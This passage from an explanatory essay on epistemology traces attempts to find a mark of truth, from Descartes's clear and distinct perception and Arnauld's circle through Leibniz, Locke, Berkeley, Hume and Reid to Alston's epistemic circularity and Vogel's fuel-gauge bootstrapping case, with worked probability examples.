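Descartes needed the explanation of error in the fourth step because, without it, God's honesty would seem to guarantee that nobody ever makes a mistake. He limited the guarantee to judgements that people cannot help assenting to.

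### Arnauld's circle

In the objections published with the *Meditations* in 1641, the French theologian Antoine Arnauld objected that Descartes's reasoning seemed circular. Descartes relied on God's existence to be sure that clear and distinct perceptions are true, but he could be sure that God exists only because he perceived this clearly and distinctly.

Descartes answered by distinguishing what people are perceiving clearly now from what they remember having perceived clearly. A geometer can't doubt that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles while following the proof. A week later, the geometer remembers only the result and that there was a proof. The geometer can then doubt the result by supposing that a creator might be deceiving him, and knowing that God exists removes this doubt. On this reading, only remembered proofs need God's guarantee. Descartes could use clear perceptions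 to prove that God exists without relying on that guarantee, because he was attending to each step as he took it.

One problem with this reading is that Descartes gave "two and three make five" and even "I exist" as examples of what a deceiving creator might put in doubt, and neither depends on remembering a long proof. The proof of God's existence also soon becomes a remembered proof itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the meditator to Sisyphus, who has to start again whenever his boulder rolls back down. And even if God guarantees whatever a person once perceived clearly, the person still has to remember correctly that the perception was clear.

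A different reading separates two things that are easy to run together. James Van Cleve stated the distinction precisely in a paper of 1979:

- For every proposition, if I perceive it clearly and distinctly, I am certain of it.
- I am certain that every proposition I perceive clearly and distinctly is true.

A person can be certain of each thing they clearly and distinctly perceive without being certain of the general rule that whatever is perceived this way is true, just as a child can be certain that this dog is barking without being certain of any general principle about hearing. Descartes could therefore begin with certainty about particular propositions, use them to prove that God exists, and only then become certain of the rule. Because the rule is a conclusion of the argument and not a premise, the argument is not circular in the way Arnauld feared. This also makes sense of Descartes's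 remark that an atheist can clearly understand a geometrical proof but does not have *scientia*, knowledge that no later argument can shake.

The meaning of "certain" at the start remains unclear. If it means only that the person cannot help believing the proposition, a mind with a built-in fault could be certain of false premises and derive a false rule from them. If it means that the person knows the proposition, then clear perception already yields knowledge before anyone has proved that God exists, which is what the doubt about a deceiving creator called into question.

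The encyclopedia describes Lex Newman and Alan Nelson's proposal for completing Descartes's defence. On their account, a person who meditates enough no longer needs a proof that God exists and is not a deceiver, because this has become as evident to them as the fact that two is even. The hypothesis of a deceiving creator then seems as incoherent as the hypothesis that they themselves do not exist. Reaching this state would end a person's doubt. But their inability to take the hypothesis seriously may reflect only how their mind works, and a deceiver could have made it work that way.

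Descartes knew this and was not much troubled by it. In his reply to the second set of objections, he wrote that if a conviction is so firm that people can never have any reason to doubt it, they have everything they could reasonably want. He asked why it should matter if someone imagines that the same conviction appears false to God or to an angel. Here he abandoned the rule's original aim of showing that clear perceptions are true, and offered unshakable conviction instead.

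### Two sincere opponents

Pierre Gassendi, a French philosopher and priest, made a more practical objection in the same volume. He argued that everyone sincerely thinks they clearly and distinctly perceive the truth of the opinion they defend. Some people even die for an opinion after seeing others die for the opposite one. Gassendi himself had once thought it perfectly clear that two lines must eventually meet if they keep getting closer together, but he later came across proofs that they need not. The curve *y* = 1/*x*, for example, is 0.1 above the horizontal axis at *x* = 10 and 0.001 above it at *x* = 1,000, but it never touches the axis. Gassendi concluded that people need a way to tell when they are wrong to think they perceive something clearly.

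Descartes agreed that people need a method for telling when they really perceive something clearly and distinctly, and said that he had supplied it. The *Meditations* teach readers to set aside all their preconceived opinions and then go through their ideas one by one, separating the clear from the obscure. He also said nobody can prove that people who die for their opinions clearly and distinctly perceive what they so stubbornly affirm. In his reply to a later critic, he added that few people correctly distinguish what they perceive from what they only think they perceive.

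Stubbornness is not clarity, and many people have never examined their opinions as Descartes recommended. But Gassendi's mistake about the lines did not come from stubbornness or religious upbringing. He could have made it even after long meditation, and it took a proof to correct him. Descartes can dismiss the case by saying that Gassendi never really perceived the matter clearly, but then he is using "clear" in a way that Gassendi could not have applied to himself at the time.

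Baruch Spinoza held that a person who has a true idea needs no further sign of its truth. Part 2, Proposition 43 of his *Ethics* (1677) states that someone who has a true idea knows at the same time that it is true, and cannot doubt it. In the note that follows, he wrote that truth is the standard both of itself and of falsity, just as light reveals both itself and darkness. He thought people find this puzzling because they imagine an idea as something mute, like a picture on a panel. A person can look at a portrait of Socrates, for example, without knowing whether it is a good likeness. Spinoza held instead that having an idea is an act of understanding.

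His example of a proportion makes the claim more plausible. The task is to find a number that stands to 3 as 2 stands to 1. A merchant may multiply 2 by 3 and divide by 1 because a teacher once told him to, and get the right answer without seeing why it is right. But with such small numbers, anyone can see directly that the answer is 6. A person who sees this does not then look for a sign that the answer is true.

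Spinoza could also explain error. He wrote that people who hold a false idea may not doubt it, but that this lack of doubt is not certainty, which is something positive. The distinction is hard to apply. Spinoza was certain he had demonstrated that there is only one substance. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who read him closely and was a better mathematician, concluded that there are infinitely many. On this account, at least one of them merely lacked doubt, but each would have thought it was the other.

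### Leibniz's demand for a test of clarity

Leibniz wanted to replace the inner sense of clarity with something people could check. In his 1684 essay *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas*, he wrote that Descartes's rule is useless without explicit criteria for what is clear and distinct, because careless people often take something to be clear when it is confused. The paper *Clearness and Distinctness in Descartes* connects this complaint with another traditional one, that the rule relies on purely subjective and psychological standards.

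Leibniz therefore gave his own definitions. A notion is clear if it enables a person to recognise the thing, and distinct if the person can also list the marks by which they recognise it. Most people have a clear but confused notion of red, since they recognise it reliably but can't explain it to a blind person. Likewise, a painter may see at once that a picture is bad but be able to say only that it lacks a certain something. An assayer's notion of gold is distinct, because the assayer can name and test for its weight, its colour and the acid that dissolves it. A notion is *adequate* if the person can also analyse each mark, and the marks of those marks, until nothing remains to analyse.

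The analysis matters because a notion can seem perfectly intelligible and still contain a contradiction. Leibniz's favourite example was the fastest possible motion. If a wheel turned with this motion and one of its spokes were extended beyond the rim, the end of the spoke would move faster than the rim, so the rim's motion would not be the fastest. Leibniz concluded that people understand the words "the fastest motion" but have no corresponding idea. He used the same reasoning against Descartes's proof of God's existence from the idea of a most perfect being. He argued that the proof works only if someone first shows that this idea contains no contradiction. He believed that it contains none, but thought that Descartes had not shown this.

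Leibniz's test has one important advantage over Descartes's. Other people can go through an assayer's list of marks or a written proof for themselves, but nobody can inspect another person's feeling of clarity. The wheel also shows how the test can go wrong, however. According to modern physics there is a fastest motion, that of light in a vacuum. Leibniz thought the notion was contradictory because anyone could see that the end of a longer spoke would move faster than the rim. The contradiction arises only because he also assumed that a rigid wheel can turn at any speed and that someone can always lengthen its spokes, and both assumptions are false.

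Even a complete analysis would show only that a notion is possible. A room at 22 °C and a room at 19 °C both involve no contradiction, so analysis cannot show which temperature a room actually has. Leibniz knew this, and for matters of fact he relied on experience and careful testing. He declined to say whether humans can ever complete an analysis, although he thought human knowledge of numbers comes close.

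### Having the mark and knowing that one has it

The Stoics, Descartes and Spinoza all face the same dilemma. A mark of truth must belong only to true beliefs, and the person who holds a belief must be able to tell whether it has the mark. Gassendi's example of the two lines shows how hard it is to meet both requirements. If only what a person really grasps counts as clear, then his belief that the lines must meet was not clear, but he had no way of knowing this until he saw the proof. If a belief is clear whenever it seems clear to the person who holds it, then his belief was clear even though it was false.

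A philosopher could claim that the ideas careful people find clear tend to be true. Only a record of cases with known answers can support this claim, because it concerns how often those ideas are true. Psychologists have since collected such records for the feeling of insight.

A better reply denies that the two situations are alike. Bernard Williams pointed out in his book on Descartes (1978) that a dreamer's inability to tell that he is dreaming does not show that a person who is awake can't tell that she is awake. Similarly, someone who understands a proof may know that they understand it, even though someone who misunderstands it may also think they do. The Academics move too quickly from "the deceived person cannot tell" to "nobody can tell". The reply allows that some people have a mark they can recognise, but it doesn't help a person who wonders which of the two situations they are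 in, which is what Gassendi wanted to know.

The claim that every true impression has a false counterpart fails for the belief "I exist". A false impression of Quintus can look like a true one because his twin could be standing there instead, but a false thought that one exists would require a thinker who did not exist. No proof about God is needed to see this. The guarantee comes from what the thought is about and the fact that someone is thinking it, and the feeling of clarity plays no part. For the same reason, the guarantee does not cover whether the thinker has a body or existed yesterday.

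Elementary arithmetic needs a different defence. The belief that two and three make five cannot be false, but that is not enough to defend it, because the belief that 7,919 is prime cannot be false either, and someone might have reached it by guessing. The simple sum differs because a person can take in the whole reason for it at once, by drawing two strokes and three more and seeing that there are five. It is hard to describe someone who understands all the words and still thinks the answer is six.

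Descartes also argued in the Third Meditation that such judgements deserve trust because no other faculty as trustworthy as the one that reveals these truths could show them to be false. A sceptic who suggests that a faulty mind could be wrong about two plus three has to reason from premises about minds and creators, which are much less evident than the sum. This does not prove that the sum is true, but it does show that anyone who gives up the sum because of the sceptic's argument is trusting a less evident judgement over a more evident one.

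The defence covers only what a person can take in at once, and people easily misjudge how much that is. In a letter of 1714, Leibniz wrote that two dice are as likely to total eleven as twelve, because he thought each total could come about in only one way. Eleven is actually twice as likely, since the first die can show five and the second six, or the other way round. Writing out all thirty-six outcomes exposes the mistake, and each line of the list is as simple as two plus three. Longer reasoning is riskier even if every step seems evident. A person who gets each step right 99 times out of 100, with independent errors, will complete a hundred-step proof without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time.

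## Force, vividness and involuntariness as marks of the real

### Locke's question

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke defined knowledge as the perception that ideas agree or disagree with one another. He used "idea" for whatever the mind is directly aware of when it perceives or thinks. He saw an objection to this definition of knowledge. A fanatic can perceive that a harpy is not a centaur as surely as a geometer perceives that a square is not a circle, so the fanatic's visions seem as certain as the geometer's reasoning. Locke therefore asked how the mind, "when it perceives nothing but its own ideas", can know that they agree with things (book IV, chapter iv, section 3).

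Locke's answer starts with simple ideas, such as white, bitter or warm, from which he thought the mind builds all its others. Nobody can invent a simple idea. Someone who has never tasted pineapple, for example, can't imagine its taste. Locke reasoned that things outside the mind must therefore produce these ideas. The idea of white corresponds to a power in the paper to cause that idea, and he thought people need no closer agreement than this. Rockwood (2016), in *Locke on Knowledge of Existence*, stresses that this agreement is a necessary causal connection and does not require the idea to resemble its cause.

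Agreement of this kind is easy to achieve and guarantees little. The misprinted thermometer's readings also correspond steadily to the temperature that causes them, but they are still wrong. Nagel's *Sensitive knowledge* raises a similar difficulty about the square tower that looks round from far away. Locke held that simple ideas, including ideas of shape, are always real and true, so he has trouble explaining the error.

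### Cinderella's slippers

Locke treated complex ideas differently according to what people use them for. An idea of a substance, such as gold, is supposed to copy something in nature, so it can be a bad copy. An idea of a *mode*, such as a triangle or adultery, is a pattern the mind puts together for its own use. It copies nothing, so Locke counted it as real if its parts are consistent. He wanted to protect mathematics and morality from the charge that they are fiction. A theorem about triangles is true even if nobody has ever found a perfect triangle.

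De Waal (1997) argues in *Locke's Criterion for the Reality of Ideas* that this criterion counts far too many ideas as real. If an idea only has to be free of contradiction, the idea of Cinderella's glass slippers is as real as the idea of a triangle. A fanatic with consistent visions then meets the criterion as well as a sober reasoner does, so Locke has not distinguished them as he set out to do.

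De Waal considers a repair that would count an idea as real only if nobody can conceive of its parts combined differently. This would exclude too much, and people also misjudge what is inconceivable. For more than two thousand years, it seemed inconceivable that a whole could be no greater than its part. Georg Cantor then showed that the even numbers pair off one to one with all the whole numbers, so there are as many even numbers as whole numbers.

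Locke could reply that calling the slippers real in this sense only means that they could exist, and that the fanatic is wrong to assert that they do. De Waal agrees that Locke can count this as an error. But then checking for consistency does not reveal the error, so Locke needs a way for people to tell whether they are sensing a thing or imagining it.

### Four reasons to trust the senses

Locke thought that people can tell whether an idea comes from an outside object, because nobody can fail to notice the difference between looking at the sun by day and thinking about it at night. On Nagel's reading, a person who sees a rose is aware both of the rose and of seeing it, and the notion of seeing already includes an outside cause. In chapter xi, Locke added four supporting reasons, some of which rest on more assumptions than others.

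Locke argued first that sensations depend on sense organs, because people born without a sense never have the ideas that belong to it. The organs alone do not produce these ideas, he said, or eyes would see colours in the dark and noses would smell roses in winter. This argument assumes an outside world from the start. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke* points out, people know about eyes, noses and darkness only by observing them, and a sceptic doubts those observations.

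Locke argued from involuntariness that sensations must have an external cause. With his eyes shut, he could call up the idea of the sun or replace it with the taste of sugar, but when he turned his open eyes to the sun at noon, he could not avoid seeing its light. A mind can check from within whether an idea is involuntary, but this does not show that the idea came from outside, because the mind may produce ideas involuntarily. Dreams and hallucinations come unbidden, and people sometimes mistake a ringing in their ears for a bell. Descartes had already suggested in the Third Meditation that a person might have an unknown faculty that produces such ideas without any help from outside.

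Locke's third reason was that burning a hand hurts but remembering the burn does not. This too is an internal check, and it helps separate sensation from memory, but it doesn't show that the cause lies outside the body. Locke's own examples include hunger, thirst and headache, which hurt even though no external object corresponds to them.

His fourth reason was that the senses support one another. Someone who doubts that a fire is real can put a hand in it. Locke also described writing on a sheet of paper. He could decide which letters would appear, but only by moving his pen with his eyes open. Once they were there, he could not wish them away. Another person could then read them aloud and produce the sounds he had planned.

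Checking whether sight and touch agree is an internal check, because it tests only their consistency. It becomes an external comparison in the modest sense if sight and touch go wrong for different reasons. A trick of the light does not affect the skin, so touch can expose a mistake of sight. But people know this only because they have learned how light and skin behave. In a dream, the sight and the feel of the fire both come from the same sleeping brain, so their agreement is no evidence that the fire is real.

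The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests combining these reasons into an argument that an outside world best explains sensations that are both involuntary and coherent. This is more promising than treating any one of the reasons as a proof, but the argument still has to show that an outside world explains these sensations better than the alternatives do.

Locke also gave a practical reply, inviting anyone who thinks that life is a dream to put a hand into a glass furnace. According to Nagel, Locke's point is that people need to know what exists only to seek pleasure and avoid pain, and the senses are good enough for that. A sceptic who wants more than guidance for action can reject this view of what knowledge is for. Nagel concludes that Locke is better at explaining why people don't doubt their senses than at justifying their lack of doubt.

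### Berkeley's real things without matter

George Berkeley agreed that people perceive only ideas, but he denied that there is any matter for the ideas to match. In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), he rejected the suggestion that ideas are copies of things outside the mind, on the grounds that "an idea can be like nothing but an idea". He said that a colour can resemble only another colour, and a shape only another shape. He also argued that if people can perceive the supposed originals, the originals are ideas too, and if they can't, it makes no sense to say that a colour is like something invisible.

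Locke could accept this about colours, because he did not think that ideas of colour resemble anything in bodies. But he thought that ideas of shape, size and motion do, and there the principle contradicts him. The principle is open to question, because very different things can share a structure. The groove of a gramophone record follows the course of a melody, although it looks nothing like a sound. Berkeley could answer that people see the groove and hear the melody, so both are ideas. This is true on his view, but it does not rule out something unperceived sharing a structure with an idea. To rule that out, he needs his separate arguments that unperceived shapes are impossible.

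Having rejected matter, Berkeley still had to say how a real fire differs from an imaginary one. He used three features of the ideas themselves:

- Ideas of sense are stronger and livelier than ideas of imagination.
- They follow one another in a steady order, which people learn from experience and describe as laws of nature.
- They do not depend on the perceiver's will. Someone who opens their eyes in daylight can't choose what to see.

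In *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713), Berkeley wrote that people can recognise even dreams as lively as waking life, because they don't connect with what happened before and afterwards. This test, like Kant's later one, relies only on the order of ideas, not on their strength. As with Ennius's dream of Homer, though, the dreamer can complete the test only after waking.

Berkeley explained ordinary mistakes as wrong expectations about what we will perceive. An oar half in the water looks bent. He held that the rower is right about what he sees at that moment and is mistaken only if he expects the oar to look bent when he lifts it out, or to feel bent when he runs a hand along it. The rower can test both expectations without comparing anything with matter. The drawback is that a belief about the oar can be false only if some possible perception would reveal the error, whereas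 Locke would have said that the inner constitution of the wood could differ from anything people will ever perceive.

Berkeley concluded that God produces sensations in people's minds, because sensations do not depend on the will. Locke had started from the same fact and concluded that material bodies produce them. So even if involuntariness shows that a sensation has an outside cause, it does not show what kind.

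### Hume on lively ideas

The Scottish philosopher David Hume based the main distinction in his theory of the mind on the force and liveliness with which perceptions strike it. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he divided everything the mind perceives into *impressions*, which include sensations and emotions, and *ideas*, the fainter copies that people use in thinking. Seeing a red apple is an impression, and picturing it afterwards is an idea.

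Hume admitted exceptions to his distinction between impressions and ideas. In sleep, fever, madness or violent emotion, ideas can come close to impressions in strength, and some impressions are so faint that people can't tell them from ideas. He thought these cases were too rare to undermine the general distinction. They may well be rare, but they show that vividness is not an infallible mark of the real, and they include the cases in which a person most needs such a mark.

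Hume explained belief in similar terms. If two people read the same book, one as a novel and the other as history, they have the same ideas in the same order, but the second reader conceives the events in a livelier way. For Hume, belief is this liveliness, which an idea gets from its connection with a present impression. Someone who hears a voice in the dark believes a person is there because they have often heard such voices from people, and the sound passes some of its force to the idea of a speaker.

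### What makes people believe and what gives them reason to

Hume's theory describes how beliefs arise, and it could be correct even if vividness were no evidence of truth. His examples suggest as much, since repetition makes an idea livelier whether or not it is true. Liars who repeat a story often enough come to remember it as if it had happened. Hume also estimated that more than half of people's opinions come from education, by which he meant the repetition of ideas since childhood.

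Whether vividness also justifies a belief depends on how often vivid ideas are true compared with faint ones. Suppose a woman has 100 images of her childhood, 80 from events she saw and 20 from stories her family told her. If 60 of the 80 are vivid but only 5 of the 20, then 60 of her 65 vivid images, or 92 percent, are genuine memories. Only 80 percent of all her images are genuine, so vividness is useful evidence. If her family then retells its stories until 15 of the 20 are vivid, only 60 of her 75 vivid images, or 80 percent, are genuine. Vividness is then no longer evidence that an image is genuine, although the images that were already vivid may feel just as they did before.

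She can't tell which situation she is in by examining the images more closely. She needs an external comparison in the modest sense, with a diary, a photograph or the account of a cousin who was there. Psychologists have since made such comparisons for vivid memories under controlled conditions.

Hume sometimes wrote as if having a reason were nothing more than feeling convinced. When a principle convinces him, he wrote, "it is only an idea, which strikes more strongly upon me". But elsewhere in the *Treatise* he gave rules for judging causes and effects, such as looking for the one circumstance in which two otherwise similar cases differ. Someone who follows these rules can correct a lively belief, because they are relying on a record of which things have occurred together rather than on how strongly an idea strikes them.

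### Why experience cannot show the link

Hume argued that the force and involuntariness of sensations do not explain why people believe in external objects. Pain is forceful and involuntary, often more so than colour or shape, yet nobody thinks that a pain goes on existing when no one feels it. He thought that the constancy and coherence of sensations explain the belief better. Someone who returns to a fire after an hour finds it burned down, as it would have if they had stayed to watch, and their imagination supplies a fire that existed the whole time. This explains why people believe in external objects, but Hume did not think it showed that they were right.

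In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume argued that experience could not show that external objects cause perceptions that resemble them. Whether they do is a question of fact, and people settle questions about causes by experience. They infer fire from smoke because they have seen the two together. But nobody has ever observed a perception alongside its object, since whatever they observe is another perception, so they have no experience from which to infer the connection.

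Hume dismissed Descartes's appeal to an honest God as "a very unexpected circuit", partly because someone who doubts the whole external world will have trouble finding evidence that God exists.

Like the comparison argument, this one is strongest when all perceptions are in doubt together. Even then, it relies on the strict rule that people can infer a cause only if they have observed causes of that sort. Biologists, however, inferred genes from patterns of inheritance long before anyone had observed one. Hume could answer that genes are still parts of bodies, and that people have observed bodies. But if explaining a pattern can be a reason to believe in an unobserved cause, then experience could support, though not prove, the view that objects cause perceptions.

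### Reid's objections

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought that the trouble began with the assumption that people perceive only ideas. Hume had supported this assumption by arguing that the table a person sees gets smaller as they walk away, but the real table does not, so what they see must be an image in the mind. Reid replied in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785) that a real table of constant size ought to look smaller from further away, so the change Hume described is what geometry predicts if people do see the real table. A table one metre wide takes up about 28 degrees of the visual field at two metres and about 14 degrees at four.

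Reid also argued that sensation, memory and imagination are different kinds of act and don't differ only in strength. He imagined a man who strikes his head hard against a wall, which gives him an impression. If the man repeats the blow more gently, on Hume's theory this should count as a memory, and if he barely touches the wall, as imagination. But these are only weaker blows, just as a faint smell is still a smell. In Reid's view, smelling a flower involves believing that the smell exists now, remembering it involves believing that it existed before, and imagining it involves neither belief.

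In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), Thomas Reid objected to Hume's account of belief as a lively idea. One man firmly believes in life after death, so on Hume's theory he has a lively idea of it. A second man has no opinion, so his idea is faint. A third firmly believes there is no such life. If his idea of it is faint, a firm belief can go with a faint idea. If it is lively, he has the same state of mind as the first man, who believes the opposite. Hume might say that the third man has a lively idea of something else, such as a final end. But a novelist can imagine both outcomes vividly and believe neither. Hume had already conceded, in the 1740 appendix to his *Treatise*, that ideas differ in ways that "force and vivacity" does not properly describe, and that he should have spoken of a different feeling.

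Reid was right that acts such as remembering and imagining differ in kind, but this difference does not give people a mark for telling them apart. Someone may believe they are remembering a childhood fire when they are imagining one from a story.

Reid's last objection was to the sceptic's demand that he give up every belief that reason does not support, including his trust in perception. Reid asked why he should trust reason more than perception, when they "came both out of the same shop". If their maker had given him one faulty faculty, the other might be faulty too.

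A common origin doesn't prove that two faculties are equally reliable, since one workshop can produce a good clock and a bad barometer. But the sceptic still needs specific grounds for preferring one faculty to the other, and mistakes such as Leibniz's about the dice show that reasoning also goes wrong. Reid's argument doesn't show that perception is reliable, however. A person could treat all the faculties alike by trusting each until there is reason to doubt it, as Reid did, or by trusting none, although anyone who argues for trusting none has to rely on reason.

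## Whether a source of belief can vouch for itself

An argument is *epistemically circular* if it relies on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable. Alston (1986) gave the problem its name in *Epistemic Circularity*. For example, people might argue that perception deserves trust because most of the beliefs they have formed by seeing, hearing and touching seem to have been right. But they learned this by seeing, hearing and touching. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Reid thought such arguments were as useless as asking a man whether he is honest.

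### The track-record argument

Suppose a birdwatcher lists 100 beliefs that she formed by looking. A friend then looks for himself in each case and finds that 97 were correct. The argument runs as follows:

1. On Monday she believed that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and there was.
2. On Tuesday she believed that there was a tree in front of her, and there was.
3. The other cases are similar, and 97 percent of the beliefs were true.
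4. So perception is generally reliable.

An argument is *logically* circular if its conclusion is one of its premises. This one isn't, because its premises are about goldfinches, trees and what someone believed about them. The circle comes from the way people know the premises. If a critic asks how the friend knows there was a goldfinch, the friend will answer that he saw it. If the critic keeps asking, the friend will eventually have to say that sight is reliable.

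Alston considered several ways to avoid the second look, but each still relied on perception. A camera could record the scene outside the window, but someone would have to look at the photographs. An ecologist might infer that a goldfinch had been there, as astronomers inferred Neptune's existence before seeing it, but the inference would start from earlier observations. The argument that perception must be reliable because it lets people predict events and because different observers agree also depends on perception, since people find out whether a prediction came true by looking and whether others agree by listening to them.

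He called a source *basic* if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability uses premises from that source. He found it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, but did not claim to have proved it. A proof from pure reason, like the one Descartes attempted, might still succeed for perception.

Alston also held that the track-record argument can justify its conclusion. Suppose people are justified in believing what their senses seem to show them unless they have a strong reason not to. The friend is then justified in believing that there was a goldfinch, even if he has never thought about whether sight is reliable. He can be justified in believing all the premises in this way, and then infer the conclusion from them. He relied on perception in practice when he formed the premises, but he did not need a justified belief that it is reliable.

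Laurence BonJour and others hold that seeing the goldfinch justifies the friend's belief only if he is also justified in believing that sight is reliable. Alston replied that if seeing is not enough without a justified belief about seeing, then the two together should not be enough without a further justified belief about the combination, and so on without end. If the demand for further beliefs can stop at some point, it can stop before the first one, so that seeing alone is enough.

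Alston accepted two limits. The argument can't persuade anyone who refuses to rely on perception even in practice, because that person will reject the premises. It also can't satisfy someone who insists on showing that every premise is justified. Showing that the friend's belief about the goldfinch is justified requires showing that such beliefs are generally true, which was the original conclusion, so the argument becomes logically circular. Alston compared this to tying something down with a rope: people can tie down any belief securely, but they can't also tie down the rope, the rope that holds that rope, and so on.

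In a 1993 book quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was less satisfied with his own result. The argument justifies its conclusion only if perception is in fact reliable, and the same holds for crystal-ball gazing. If crystal balls are reliable, their record will show it. The argument therefore doesn't help someone who wants to know which sources to trust.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge

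Jonathan Vogel published an example in 2000 that makes the problem harder to live with. A driver called Roxanne has an accurate fuel gauge, but she has no evidence about whether it is accurate. In the version that Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, gives, she can't see into the tank and doesn't remember when she last filled it. She reasons like this:

1. The gauge reads "full".
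2. So the tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right today.

The next day the gauge reads "¼", so she believes the tank is a quarter full and again notes that the gauge is right. After ten days she has ten successes and no failures, so she concludes the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this reasoning *bootstrapping*.

Vogel used the example to argue against *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full". Because the gauge is also reliable, she is justified in believing that the tank is full. The remaining steps are ordinary deduction and induction. Reliabilism therefore implies that she is justified in believing that the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked it against anything.

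Giving up induction would not solve the problem. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, imagines that Roxanne already knows the gauge is either always right or always wrong. A single reading would then let her deduce that it is always right.

### The probability of passing

A short calculation shows why the ten successes give Roxanne no evidence that her gauge works. Suppose the tank can be at any of five levels, all equally likely each morning because her brother drives the car or adds fuel overnight. A good gauge always shows the correct level, while a bad one shows a level at random and so is right one time in five. Roxanne starts out thinking her gauge is equally likely to be good or bad.

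Her procedure produces a notebook in which every entry is a success. Since she takes the level in the tank from the gauge itself, she will record a success every day, whatever the gauge reads:

- P(ten successes | good gauge) = 1
- P(ten successes | bad gauge) = 1

The ratio of these two numbers is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over the other. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after seeing a result equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Here the ratio is 1, so Roxanne's odds stay at 1 to 1, and more days of results would not change them.

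Comparing the gauge with an accurate dipstick would make the test informative. A good gauge matches the dipstick with probability 1 and a bad one with probability 0.2, so each match multiplies the odds that the gauge is good by 5. Three matches would raise those odds from even to 125 to 1, a probability of 99.2 percent. One mismatch would show that the gauge was bad. The dipstick is an external comparison in the modest sense, because a fault in the gauge does not affect it.

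Titelbaum calls Roxanne's procedure a *no-lose investigation* because she knows in advance that it may justify her in trusting the gauge but can't justify her in distrusting it. He argues that no correct theory of justification allows this, and illustrates the point with a king who wants to know whether his jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has had any, and otherwise to invent convincing ones. The king will hear love stories in either case, so he can't learn from them whether the jester is a seducer, even if they are true.

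A reliabilist could object that Roxanne's evidence is the fuel in the tank rather than her notebook. Ten real matches between the gauge and the fuel would favour a good gauge by almost ten million to one. But the same assumptions determine how confident she should be of each match. When the gauge reads "full", the probability that the tank is full is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Roxanne treats this 60 percent as certainty, writes down "full", and then counts the added certainty as evidence about the gauge. The reliabilist can avoid this conclusion only by denying that the information available to Roxanne limits how confident she should be.

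### Several copies of one newspaper

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave an example in section 265 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Someone wants to check that he has remembered a train's departure time correctly, so he pictures a page of the timetable. This confirms nothing unless his memory of the page is correct. Wittgenstein compared him to a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true.

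A second copy of a newspaper can reveal a smudge in the first, but their agreement is no evidence that the reporter was accurate, because the copies would be just as likely to agree if the reporter was wrong.

An argument that perception is reliable because of its track record can fail, even though perception is used to check that record. A birdwatcher may see a goldfinch at the window, for example, and a friend may look and see none. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman argued that if eyesight were randomly unreliable, people would form many inconsistent beliefs and would notice. The consistency of what people see is therefore some evidence against random error, but not against a systematic fault that would make both the birdwatcher and the friend see a goldfinch where there was none.

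### Knowledge that comes too easily

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem arises for reliabilism and for every other theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. McBride retells Cohen's best-known case in *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2017). Cohen is about to buy a red table for his son, who worries that it may be a white table with red lights shining on it. Cohen answers that the table looks red, so it is red, and therefore it isn't white with red lights shining on it. The reasoning is valid, but it should not reassure his son.

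Probability again explains why. Suppose that out of 1,000 tables in furniture shops, 200 are red, 2 are white but lit by red lights, and the rest don't look red. The chance that a table picked at random is a white one under red lights is 0.2 percent. If the table looks red, it must be one of 202, and the chance rises to about 1 percent. That it looks red is excellent evidence that it is red, but also slight evidence for the trick that worried the boy. Carrying the table to a window would test for the trick, and so would asking how often shops use coloured lights. Cohen objected that his opponents make this sort of evidence irrelevant.

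Requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it would block easy knowledge, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it would also make knowledge impossible. People can learn that a source is reliable only by knowing that some of the beliefs it produces are true, and they need a source for that knowledge too. Since nobody has infinitely many sources, they will eventually come back to one they have already used. James Van Cleve concluded that philosophers have to choose between easy knowledge and none.

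Coherentists have tried to avoid the choice by saying that people gain both kinds of knowledge at once, when their beliefs about the world and about their own faculties fit together well enough. Van Cleve answered that this changes only the time at which people gain the knowledge. Roxanne would still go through the same steps and reach the same conclusion about her gauge.

### Where the reasoning goes wrong

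Some philosophers hold that Roxanne may believe that the tank is full but may not use this belief as evidence that the gauge is reliable. *Epistemic Circularity and Transmission Failure* rejects epistemically circular arguments in general, on the grounds that they don't pass justification from their premises to their conclusion. Jonathan Weisberg also proposed a general ban on the type of reasoning used in bootstrapping. Igor Douven and Christoph Kelp replied in *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) that a ban would also exclude good reasoning, and that more modest restrictions are enough to block Roxanne's reasoning.

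Barnett thinks that a restriction on self-support blocks Roxanne's reasoning at too late a step. If she is justified in believing both that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, she can hardly suspend judgement about whether the gauge is right today. If she is justified in believing that it has made no mistakes in ten varied readings, she can hardly suspend judgement about whether it is reliable. Anyone who accepts her belief about the tank but rejects her conclusion has to reject one of these steps, and rejecting either leaves her with an odd combination of attitudes. He concludes that her mistake was to trust an unchecked gauge about the fuel.

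To support this diagnosis, he describes a man called Raymond on an island of knights, who answer every question correctly, knaves, who answer every question incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. Raymond asks an islander, "Are you a knight?" and the islander says yes. Knights and knaves always say yes to this question, and fools say yes half the time. If the three types are equally common, the answer raises the probability that the islander is a knight from 33 to 40 percent, but it raises the probability that he is a knave by the same amount. Raymond would learn more by asking whether two and two make four, because he already knows the answer. A yes would rule out knaves and raise the probability of a knight to 67 percent.

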